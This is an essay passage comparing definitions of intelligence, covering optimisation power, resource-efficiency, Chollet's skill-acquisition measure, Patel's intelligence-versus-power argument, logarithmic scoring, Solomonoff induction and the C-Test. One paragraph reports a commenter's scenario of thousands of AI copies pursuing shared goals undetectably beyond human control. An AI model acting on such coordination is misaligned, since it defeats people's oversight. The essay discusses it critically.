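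The author also thought that charisma and strength belong to a person in a way that money does not. The commenter agreed about charisma, since an algorithm can have social skills or learn them quickly, but pointed out that an algorithm can't be physically strong.

Both seem to be right. The gift doesn't change the formula's result, but nobody can test a person in every computable environment. People judge intelligence by what someone achieves in this world with the money they already have, so they need some way to allow for that money.

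### Dividing by the resources used

Muehlhauser uses a similar example in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, where he imagines getting ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. To avoid counting such wealth as intelligence, he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", Yudkowsky's phrase, and divides an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. He gives another reason for dividing in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If two agents are about equally good at getting what they want, but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently.

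Dividing requires a number for success, and Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One lists all the outcomes that could have happened and ranks them by the agent's preferences. If there are $N$ outcomes, and $n$ of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent's optimisation power is

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n} \text{ bits}.$$

For example, suppose there are 1,024 flights to Lisbon next month, all at different prices, and a traveller wants the cheapest. Finding it counts as 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Finding the fourth cheapest counts as 8 bits, and finding the 512th cheapest counts as 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of flights that would have been good enough.

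If the traveller takes ten minutes to find the cheapest flight, they achieve 1 bit per minute. A second traveller who spends six seconds and finds the 512th cheapest achieves 10 bits per minute. Dividing by time makes the second traveller ten times as intelligent, which can't be right.

The ratio also works poorly for the gift. Suppose the beekeeper can achieve a 20-bit result by spending 10,000 dollars and a 40-bit result by spending the whole billion. Spending the billion gets her twice as many bits for 100,000 times as much money, so her score falls by a factor of 50,000. Dividing was meant to stop the gift from raising her measured intelligence, but it makes her look far less intelligent when she spends the gift.

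A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, described a case in which a trivial program scores extremely well. The program must output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only all ones and all zeros are acceptable, so a correct answer counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, yet a few lines of code can produce it almost instantly. Another program must output ten million digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This task is much harder, but success counts as fewer bits because far more outputs are acceptable. Dividing by resources widens the gap between their scores, because the trivial program also uses fewer resources.

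Yudkowsky replied that the easy task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. It would be the harder of the two for a mind that could only guess and be told "right" or "wrong". That is true, but it means the number of bits measures how rare a good result is, and finding a rare result can take very little intelligence.

He also said that it is more natural to measure optimisation across many problems than on one. This is the purpose of "cross-domain", and it counts against a program that can only print ones. But the ratio can still favour a narrow gadget over a person. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, each worth up to 10 bits. A gadget solves one using one unit of energy, and a person solves all hundred using 1,000 units. The gadget gets 10 bits per unit and the person gets 1.

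The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested using a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. One could then ask how much better a system would do with a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky thought this was open to some of the same objections, but he admitted that his own division was "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind may well be much better designed. Random guessing would take about $2^{40}$ tries, roughly a trillion, to reach a 40-bit result, and about a trillion times as many to reach an 80-bit one. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind is hardly better than guessing, while the second is hundreds of billions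 of times better.

Yudkowsky still wanted to take resources into account, because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers. Natural selection has produced remarkable things, but it took 3.85 billion years and an enormous number of trials. He thought engineers with the same resources would do overwhelmingly better. He suggested he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

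The partial ordering is less ambitious than the ratio but works better. It gives the right answer about the beekeeper, who does no better after the gift than before it if she has the same budget both times. It also gives the hasty traveller no credit for stopping early, since comparing the two travellers would require giving them equal time. Muehlhauser mentions in a footnote that one could instead subtract a penalty for the resources an agent uses. A gadget that achieves almost nothing using almost no resources would then score about zero, but somebody would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

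### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition at all

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. Several other definitions, including one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, mention limited resources, but Legg and Hutter considered this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent faces them, so the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way to compute, and it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Its brain is much smaller than a human's, but they don't think people would call the rat more intelligent than a human.

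They still regard efficiency as important for engineers, who want as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computation. Their measure also covers one kind of efficiency, because an agent that needs less experience to learn which actions earn reward will collect more reward.

Muehlhauser's two agents and Legg and Hutter's rat involve different resources, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. A builder who puts up the same house with half as many bricks seems clever because she decided how to use them, whereas the rat did not decide how to use its neurons. Waste is a sign of bad choices, and we can count it against an agent without dividing its performance by the resources it used if we include using fewer bricks among its goals. Legg and Hutter's formula can also count waste this way, since it includes environments in which waste reduces reward. There seems to be no similar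 reason to penalise an agent for the size of its brain.

### Discounting what was built in or practised

An agent can also do well because of preparation. Deep Blue played chess brilliantly, but its engineers did much of the thinking that made this possible. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. That skill reveals little about how the system would cope with something new.

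Chollet instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks. Priors are whatever the system has before it begins to learn, and experience is the practice or data it gets. The definition also includes scope, which is the range of tasks, and generalization difficulty, which is how far the tasks differ from what the system has prepared for. If two systems have similar priors and a similar amount of practice at tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more simply, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

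Suppose a Spanish speaker takes 300 hours to learn Portuguese and a Japanese speaker takes 500 hours to reach the same level. The Spanish speaker already knew a similar grammar and thousands of similar words, so the Japanese speaker may have shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. Part of the trader's success would likewise come from twenty years of experience in the market. To judge the trader's intelligence, one would have to see how quickly they learned an unfamiliar business.

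Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, does not penalise preparation in itself. In Two Coins, a player who already knows that the coins are biased towards heads will guess "two" from the first round and earn more than someone who has to find out. The formula gives full credit for this, wherever the knowledge came from. It does, however, penalise preparation as narrow as Deep Blue's.

Chollet's discount covers one use of the billion-dollar gift. If the beekeeper hires the world's best tutors, their lessons count as experience, and she gets credit only for what she makes of them. The discount doesn't help when she uses the money to get results directly, for example by paying someone else to keep the bees. It is also hard to apply exactly, because Chollet defined the quantities with algorithmic information theory, which includes Kolmogorov complexity, and because nobody has a list of everything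 that evolution built into the human brain.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, is partly sympathetic to Chollet's definition. One speaker strongly favours it. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to the efficient acquisition of skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The doubt seems reasonable. An old judge who learns slowly but reasons superbly about the law would have little intelligence by Chollet's definition, yet most people would still call her intelligent. Chollet wanted a measure that would guide research towards systems that can handle what their developers did not foresee, and he did not present his definition as the only correct one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, still uses it for this purpose. But when Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, it would have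 mattered little to him that the machine's skill came from its developers.

### Counting only mental work

Perhaps the simplest way to exclude money and physical strength is to count only mental abilities. Ngo did something similar by restricting the definition to "cognitive" tasks. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply to a critic, uses "intelligence" as a convenient label for power that comes neither from an agent's bodily strength nor from the particulars of its surroundings.

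The post about the billion dollars called this helpful but incomplete, because it leaves "mental" undefined. Listing examples such as learning, reasoning and remembering doesn't explain why those abilities count as mental. The post suggested that intelligence is whatever helps an agent choose or develop plans that serve its values, as well as carry them out. Wealth and charisma mostly help with carrying them out.

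Some people mean well but have plans that do harm. More intelligence may lead them to notice the harm and change their plans, while more money may only help them do the same harm faster. This is a good reason to have separate words for intelligence and resources, however exactly intelligence is defined.

Charisma is a difficult case for the suggestion. Part of it is a pleasant voice or a handsome face, which helps someone carry out a plan. Another part is knowing what a particular audience wants to hear, which helps someone choose what to say. On this account, the second part belongs to intelligence, so a politician who judges an audience perfectly is showing some intelligence, even if they can't do algebra.

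Money can also help the beekeeper choose plans, since she could hire advisers. When Yudkowsky proposed his measure, Hanson asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Another reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. The beekeeper and her advisers may choose better plans than she would alone, but the extra intelligence belongs to the advisers, and without them she would be no better at choosing than before.

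This answer depends on knowing what counts as part of the agent. That is usually clear for a person with advisers, but less clear for a company or for a program that can call other programs.

### Stalin and the steam engineer

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation that made him doubt the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. When he gave that definition, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three very competent and clever, but says people don't picture Trump "but more so" when they think of superintelligence. He concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

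One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas and shape-rotation puzzles. Patel points out that the most powerful people are not the best at this. He suspects that this skill has less to do with extreme power than height does, and notes that physicists are not running the world.

He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. He thinks people get the wrong idea from games like Go and Diplomacy because their designers isolated one kind of strategic reasoning and made it decide the result.

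Patel also thinks that intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel attributes this to spillovers, since people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better. The national correlation alone isn't enough to establish this, because rich countries can also afford better schools and health care, which may raise test scores. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks this helped it build a global empire.

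In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) made a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. He objected to what he saw as its assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. MIRI replied that Bostrom had assumed nothing so strong, and that the claim is trivial if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power. Patel's objection makes this triviality a problem for anyone who uses the goal definition. If intelligence is power, then "more intelligent machines will be more powerful" is true by definition, so it gives no reason to expect anything of real machines.

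### Which replies work

The definition requires an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and Stalin succeeded in one. Nobody knows how he would have done as a merchant in medieval Venice or a junior researcher in a physics laboratory, so the definition doesn't make him the most intelligent person who ever lived. But this answer is incomplete, because as a dictator he could have steelworks built, films changed and rivals shot, which looks like success in several domains.

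But he did all of this through the same office, which is a resource like the beekeeper's billion. When a US president's term ends, at noon on 20 January, the president loses most of the power to achieve goals but is still just as intelligent. This seems to be the best reply to Patel, and Patel's own explanation supports it. If Trump is powerful because people accept the authority of the US government, then most of his power lies in his environment, and a measure that compares agents in the same position would not count that power toward his intelligence.

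But Stalin had to win his office. He was a cobbler's son who beat many ambitious rivals, and he should get some credit for that under the goal definition. Beating them probably took an unusual understanding of people, which a test of mentally rotating shapes would not measure. It is unclear how much credit he deserves, because someone was likely to win, and the winner of a single contest may not be the most able contestant. As with the trader, repeated success would be better evidence of ability.

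The physicists' lack of power also doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated traits, say intelligence, charm, ambition and luck, each of which follows a bell curve. Someone six standard deviations above average in power would be among the eight or so most powerful people in the world. On average, such a person would be only three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about eleven million people would be more intelligent than that. So the most powerful people could be much more intelligent than most people without being among the most intelligent. Patel's suspicion that the connection is very weak could still be right, but settling that would require data on the actual correlation, and he gives none.

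Ambition also matters, because the definition concerns what people are able to achieve, whether or not they try, and many physicists have never tried to run anything larger than a laboratory. Trevithick is a harder case, since he presumably did not want to die poor. He succeeded at building engines but failed to make money from them, which suggests that he was very able in engineering and less able, or unlucky, in business. His poverty is good evidence that wealth is a bad measure of intelligence, but not much evidence against a definition that covers engineering as well as business.

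Patel grants that an AI could seek power, but he thinks that training AIs to be good at valuable tasks like coding doesn't make them much better at getting it. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that an AI's owners can run as many copies of it as they have computers for, and that thousands of nearly identical copies might pursue shared goals in ways that people could not prevent or even detect. Among humans, those who understand physics and those who can command a crowd are usually different people, who have to find each other and cooperate. The commenter thought that one AI could in principle combine both abilities.

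This is a serious reply to Patel's forecast, but it assumes that the copies would share goals, and cooperating with each other would not by itself give them the authority that people grant to a president. The reply also does not defend the definition, because the number of copies depends on how much computing power someone has paid for. A thousand copies may achieve far more than one for much the same reason that the beekeeper achieves more with a billion dollars.

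## Intelligence as the synthesis of information

A billion dollars would not by itself enable the beekeeper to answer any more questions about bees, the law or the price of copper. Intelligence is therefore easier to distinguish from money and power if we define it as the synthesis of information than as the ability to achieve goals. The distinction is still imperfect, because she could spend some of the money on market data and satellite pictures and soon know things that more intelligent people don't. Comparing people's intelligence fairly requires giving them the same evidence and looking at what they conclude from it.

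### From collecting facts to modelling the world

The least demanding version of the definition is the ability to acquire and organise information. The word "intelligence" still has a similar sense in "military intelligence", and *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) notes that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, equated intelligence with information in letters from 1939. J. A. Horst, one of the researchers in Legg and Hutter's survey, distinguished "native intelligence", the information content of a system, from "performance intelligence", its success at achieving goals in a complicated environment.

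This version of the definition would count a library as intelligent, which was Legg and Hutter's objection to Henmon. Their remedy, that knowledge must serve some purpose, brings goals back into the definition. It seems better to require that an intelligent system reach conclusions that nobody put into it. A library may hold a railway timetable and a newspaper report of a cancelled train, but a reader has to combine them to work out that a suspect could not have reached York by noon.

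Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the brain research company Numenta, has a more demanding definition. "Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world," he writes in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He compares the model to a map, which can show the way to a town but doesn't give anyone a reason to go there. Hawkins thinks the model is in the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and that drives such as hunger and fear come from older areas. When an animal is hungry, its neocortex may supply two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The animal follows the river because the older areas produce a fear of tigers. Many neuroscientists would object to dividing the brain so cleanly, but the definition does not depend on that division.

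In Numenta's podcast episode *Conversation with Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins says he would judge a system's intelligence by how rich its model is and how it works, rather than by the tasks it can do. A dog is fairly intelligent but could never pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is a person. A Portuguese speaker would also fail if the judge spoke only English. And engineers can always build a machine that is very good at one task and nothing else. A chess computer might record all its knowledge in terms of squares on the board, which is excellent for chess but useless for learning the shape of a coffee cup. People have what he calls a reference frame, a more general way of recording where things are in relation to one another, like the x, y and z coordinates of geometry.

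These examples count against the Turing test, but not against Legg and Hutter's definition, which also ranks the chess computer very low. Hawkins disagrees with Legg and Hutter because he thinks the model itself is the intelligence, whatever anyone does with it. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which describes software based on his theory, presents learned models as a means to "a variety of goals", which are not part of the models themselves.

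Hawkins also describes two kinds of brain damage. Some patients can reach out and grasp a cup but can't tell by looking what it is, and are surprised to find out when they touch it. Others recognise the cup at once but don't know how to move a hand to it. On Hawkins's account, both kinds of patient have lost knowledge, so the difference between them isn't a split between doing and understanding. The first can no longer model the object, and the second have lost track of where it is in relation to the body.

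Hochberg doesn't think having a model is enough for intelligence. He points out that the physical laws governing gases and liquids are models "of a sort", but gases and liquids have no goals and can't choose between alternatives. He therefore defines intelligence as resolving uncertainty in a way that produces a result or achieves a goal. The gas example does little to refute Hawkins, who requires a system to *learn* its model, which a gas doesn't do. The objection is stronger for a system that learns a great deal and never uses what it learns, though it is less obvious that people would refuse to call that system intelligent.

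A world model also has to predict the effects of actions, not just continue a pattern. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of the environment, which predicts observations from actions, from a model that predicts actions and observations together. Someone who has watched a barometer for years may predict storms well without knowing whether pushing the needle down would cause one. A world model should correctly predict the effect of pushing the needle, even if nobody has ever done it.

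Under the strongest version of this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can turn evidence into accurate answers to a wide range of questions, including questions about what would happen if things were different.

### How to score a prediction

A model inside someone's head is hard to inspect, but anyone can check a prediction against what happens. Uncertain predictions are harder to score, since a person who says the sky will "probably" be blue is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it turns out grey. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how to score them.

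Suppose a forecaster believes that the sky is blue with probability 0.8 and grey with probability 0.2, and someone pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to the true colour. If she honestly says 80%, she can expect

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If she says 100%, she gets 1 when the sky is blue and nothing when it is grey, so she can expect 0.80. The rule pays her to exaggerate. (The supplement gives 0.64 for the honest answer, which leaves out the 0.04 she earns from grey skies.)

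Scoring her by the *logarithm* of the probability solves this. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the score is a penalty, and the best score is the one closest to zero.

| She says the chance of blue is | Score if blue | Score if grey | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.93 |

Under logarithmic scoring, people get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe, without understating or exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes in a probability $p$ and reports $q$ has an expected score of $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest when $q = p$. Reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty.

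Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithmic rule has the further advantage that a forecaster gets the same total score whether she answers one big question or splits it into smaller ones. If she gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground a probability of 0.9 given a blue sky, then she gives "blue and dry" a probability of 0.72. Her score for the combined answer is $\ln 0.72 = -0.33$, which is the sum of her scores for the separate answers, $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ and $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$.

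None of these calculations depend on what weather the forecaster wants, but nobody can say whether Bob did well to end up with a pineapple pizza without knowing whether he likes pineapple. Good forecasters with the same evidence should also come to similar conclusions, since only one set of events will happen, whereas good generals with the same evidence may still be trying to defeat each other.

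But people still have to choose the questions. Suppose the analyst predicts copper prices better than a retired football coach, and the coach predicts football results better than the analyst. A test with ninety questions about copper and ten about football will probably favour the analyst, and a test with the numbers reversed will probably favour the coach. The facts determine the right answers, but not how many questions there should be on each subject. One could write the definition as

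$$S(\pi) = \sum_q w(q)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_\pi(\text{the true answer to } q)\right],$$

where $P_\pi$ is the probability that system $\pi$ gives to an answer after seeing the evidence, and $w(q)$ is the weight of question $q$. This looks a lot like Legg and Hutter's formula and has the same weak point, which is the choice of weights. It differs in that every question rewards the same thing, accuracy, whereas Legg and Hutter's environments can reward anything.

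### Compression and Solomonoff induction

Some people prefer to define intelligence as the ability to compress data, which is mathematically almost the same as the ability to predict it. A program that compresses text gives short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for something with probability $P$ is $-\log_2 P$ bits long. After a "q" in English, a good model might give "u" a probability of 99%, so encoding the "u" takes only about 0.014 bits. A program that assigned equal probability to all 26 letters would need 4.7 bits. Apart from the choice of units, the length of the compressed text is the predictor's total penalty under the logarithmic rule.

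Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a test of text compression. Compressing text well depends on predicting it, which can require a lot of understanding. For example, following the argument helps a reader guess the last word of "he could not have reached York by noon, because the train was cancelled". Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can use general knowledge and follow the logic of a text, needed about 1. Those figures predate large language models, which learn by predicting text. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. They also noted that a young child knows a great deal about how to interact with the world, but that this knowledge would be of little help in compressing an encyclopedia.

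Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. As new data arrive, it discards the programs that got them wrong. To predict the next symbol, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that would print each possibility. If $M(x)$ is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$, the probability that the next symbol is $b$ is

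$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)},$$

apart from a technical adjustment for programs that stop printing.

For example, suppose the data so far are 01010101, and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 16-bit program prints "01" four times and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^6 = 64$ times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 64/65, or about 98%. If the next symbol is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program and gives the longer one all the weight.

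The real method uses infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out exactly. But Solomonoff's predictions approach the true probabilities whenever the data come from a process whose probabilities a program could calculate. The simpler the process, the lower the limit on the total error. The method depends on the same preference for simplicity as Legg and Hutter's formula, so people who reject that preference will not accept the method as an ideal. For those who accept it, Solomonoff induction describes exactly what it would be to draw the best conclusions from evidence, even though it receives no rewards and takes no actions.

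### The C-Test

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used similar ideas to make a test that people can actually take. In one item of his C-Test, the task is to find the missing letter in

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, \_

The answer is "g" because the series alternates between two sequences, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other going forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). This item has a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for the simpler series "a, d, g, j". Other items have the gap in the middle, so the test taker has to explain a pattern instead of continuing it.

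To calculate these numbers, Hernández-Orallo replaced Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's computable measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. He also chose items in which one pattern is much simpler than any other that fits, so that each item has a clear answer and the choice of reference machine matters less. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter considered the results intuitively reasonable. In 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

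Legg and Hutter point out that a high score on an intelligence test is better evidence about a person than about a machine. When a person does well, we can assume they don't just have a collection of special methods for solving test questions. A computer might have only those methods and be nearly useless at anything else. A letter series also contains all the evidence needed to complete it, whereas no one tells the analyst in advance which facts about mines, strikes and exchange rates matter to the price of copper.

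### Prediction and the ability to benefit from it

Joseph Chen gives a broader argument for prediction. Suppose someone expects the walk to school to take 30 minutes and leaves exactly 30 minutes before class. After 20 minutes they are only halfway there, so they change their prediction, start running and arrive on time. Other definitions mention achieving goals but rarely explain how an agent does it. Chen argues that the agent predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the best action. An agent that couldn't do this would in effect be acting at random.

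However, Chen doesn't think prediction is enough. It explains how the walker knows about being late, but not why the walker starts to run. Chen's own definition therefore also requires "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be.

In Chen's example, two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil for now, expecting it to become cheaper. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. Their predictions are equally accurate, but Chen considers the one who reserved the presses more intelligent.

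Most people would probably agree, but adding benefit to the definition makes intelligence depend on what people want. We can score the predictions about the harvest without knowing what either person wants, but we can't score the benefit that way, because someone who doesn't care about money has little reason to rent out olive presses. Chen admits that judgements of benefit are partly subjective. An observer who believes that licking a wound helps it heal will consider an animal that does so intelligent, and one who believes it causes infection will not. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence is partly subjective too. That may be so, but prediction was attractive as a definition because it could be scored without knowing what anyone wants.

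It is also unclear that thinking of possibilities contributes only to benefit. Chen argues that people should be able to predict their own chess games exactly as well as games on television, so coming up with moves can't be part of prediction. But a forecaster has to come up with possibilities too. Chen says that when something happens that a person had never considered, adjusting the old probabilities isn't enough, and the person has to redo the prediction from the beginning. Someone who had thought of more possibilities would have been better prepared, so this kind of creativity would help the analyst as much as the trader.

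Chen also distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Reactive prediction is fast and needs a trigger, as when someone sees a truck coming and jumps aside. Spontaneous prediction works over longer periods without a trigger, and includes making plans, forming hypotheses and revising them as evidence comes in. Chen argues that the AI agents in wide commercial use aren't intelligent, because they mostly have only the reactive kind and cannot benefit from their predictions. The claim about planning already looks out of date, because AI agents can now spend hours planning, testing and revising a piece of software. They usually need somebody to give them the task, but so does the analyst, who may spend a week on a client's question.

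Chen's proposed test for a laundry robot would measure the two abilities separately. Testers would ask the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, to test its predictions, and then check how wet the clothes were at the end. A robot could answer well and still leave the clothes out in the rain. Chen would take this as a sign of missing intelligence, while someone who defines intelligence as synthesis would say it had failed at something else.

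### Whether a right answer is just another goal

Legg and Hutter could reply that prediction already has a goal, which is to be right. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes how to fit a prediction test into their framework. The observation is the latest symbol in the sequence, and the reward can be 1 if the agent predicted it correctly and 0 if it didn't.

Tasks like this take place in what researchers call passive environments. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) defines these as environments whose observations and rewards do not depend on the agent's actions, and suggests that sequence prediction may be the only reasonable example. Taken literally, this definition excludes sequence prediction, because the reward depends on whether the agent predicts correctly. The agent can affect its reward, but not what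 it observes next. Two Coins is passive in this sense because guessing "two" doesn't change how the coins land, whereas chess is active because every move changes the position.

Legg and Hutter summarise how the ideal systems and the tests are related in a small table.

| | Ideal agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environments | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environments | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

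AIXI uses Solomonoff's method of prediction but also chooses actions, and universal intelligence extends the C-Test in a similar way. This is why Legg and Hutter remark on the "insightful spectator".

Active environments, unlike passive ones, can also contain traps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes two environments. In one, an agent whose first action is 0 earns the full reward in every round, and an agent whose first action is 1 never earns anything. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of doing well, however intelligent it is. In a passive environment, an agent that makes a wrong prediction loses some reward, but the sequence continues as it would have anyway, and the agent can learn from its mistake.

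Formally, the synthesis of information can be a special case of achieving goals, but one can also argue the reverse. "Which action would earn the most reward here?" has a right answer, and a system that could answer every such question would know how to achieve any goal. It would lack only the disposition to act on the answers. Chen similarly describes problem solving as predicting the best action. If each ability can be described in terms of the other, we can't use these descriptions to decide which one to call "intelligence".

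Although synthesis is a special case of achieving goals, it can rank systems differently from a measure that covers all tasks. Suppose an analyst scores 0.9 on passive tasks and 0.2 on active ones, while a trader scores 0.4 and 0.6. On passive tasks alone, the analyst scores higher, 0.9 to 0.4. When both kinds of task count, the ranking depends on their weights. The trader leads by 0.56 to 0.34 if passive tasks have 20% of the weight, and the analyst leads by 0.69 to 0.46 if they have 70%.

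The goal also need not belong to the system being tested. In the formula, the reward is part of the environment, so testers can use it to score a system that doesn't aim to be right, just as a person can mark a pocket calculator's answers. A system that answers questions is easy to observe even if only the person asking has a goal, such as finding out when to sell copper. This counters one of Legg and Hutter's reasons for setting aside intelligence without goals, namely that it would be unobservable.

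Finally, accuracy differs from most goals because one achieves it by making one's answers fit the world, rather than by making the world fit the goal. A forecaster who predicts rain and sees a clear sky should change the forecast, while a farmer who wants rain has no reason to stop wanting it and may start digging an irrigation ditch. In a passive environment, a predictor's answers have no effect on what happens, so it can improve its score only by making them fit the world. The analyst's market may not be passive. If enough clients buy copper because the analyst predicted that its price would rise, their buying alone can make the prediction come true.

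## Whether a system can understand the world without pursuing goals

The analyst doesn't trade, but a human analyst still has goals, such as keeping clients. It is less clear whether a system could understand copper, weather and people as well as the best experts do without pursuing goals. One argument that it could starts from the premise that we can describe any effective chooser by what it expects and what it prefers. As choosers improve, their expectations become more alike, but their preferences need not. On this argument, expectations and preferences are therefore separate, and engineers could build a system that has expectations but no preferences.

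### Describing a chooser by beliefs and preferences

Support for the opening step comes from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns a person who chooses between gambles with known probabilities and whose preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles. Her preferences don't run in a circle, as they would if she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, provided that the other 70% is the same in both gambles. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. We can then give each outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$, its utility, such that she prefers gamble $A$ to gamble $B$ exactly when

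$$\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o) > \sum_o P_B(o)\,U(o).$$

Someone who breaks the conditions will sometimes do badly by her own standards. If the woman with circular preferences has tea, she will pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. She then has the drink she started with and is three pennies poorer.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the less obvious example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing, and the fox refuses. If the grapes were worth having, the fox was wrong to refuse, and if they weren't, he wasted energy jumping. He has let his failure to reach the grapes change his prediction of how they taste.

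Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any mind that does something difficult very well is, at least implicitly, doing what they call prediction and steering. They cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for both, but that theorem takes probabilities as given and derives only utilities. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, using stronger assumptions.

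The umbrella example shows that the two kinds of work can vary separately. Both people gave rain a 70% chance, but only the one who strongly disliked getting wet had reason to take an umbrella. Even if both knew that it would rain, the umbrella would save that person 8 units of annoyance and the other none.

### Why predictions converge and goals need not

People who start with different beliefs tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters are estimating how often a coin lands heads. One starts as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so her estimate is 50%. The other starts as if he had seen eight heads and two tails, so his is 80%. After ten real tosses with seven heads, their estimates are 67% and 75%. After a thousand tosses with 700 heads, they are 70.0% and 70.1%. But they can't learn whether heads is a good result from watching the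 tosses, however many they see.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference between predicting and pursuing goals matters for engineering. Almost any program that gets good at predicting the next picture from a webcam aimed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, and none will expect plaid. More data and computing power may well correct a program's mistaken predictions, but they will only make a system with the wrong goal better at achieving it.

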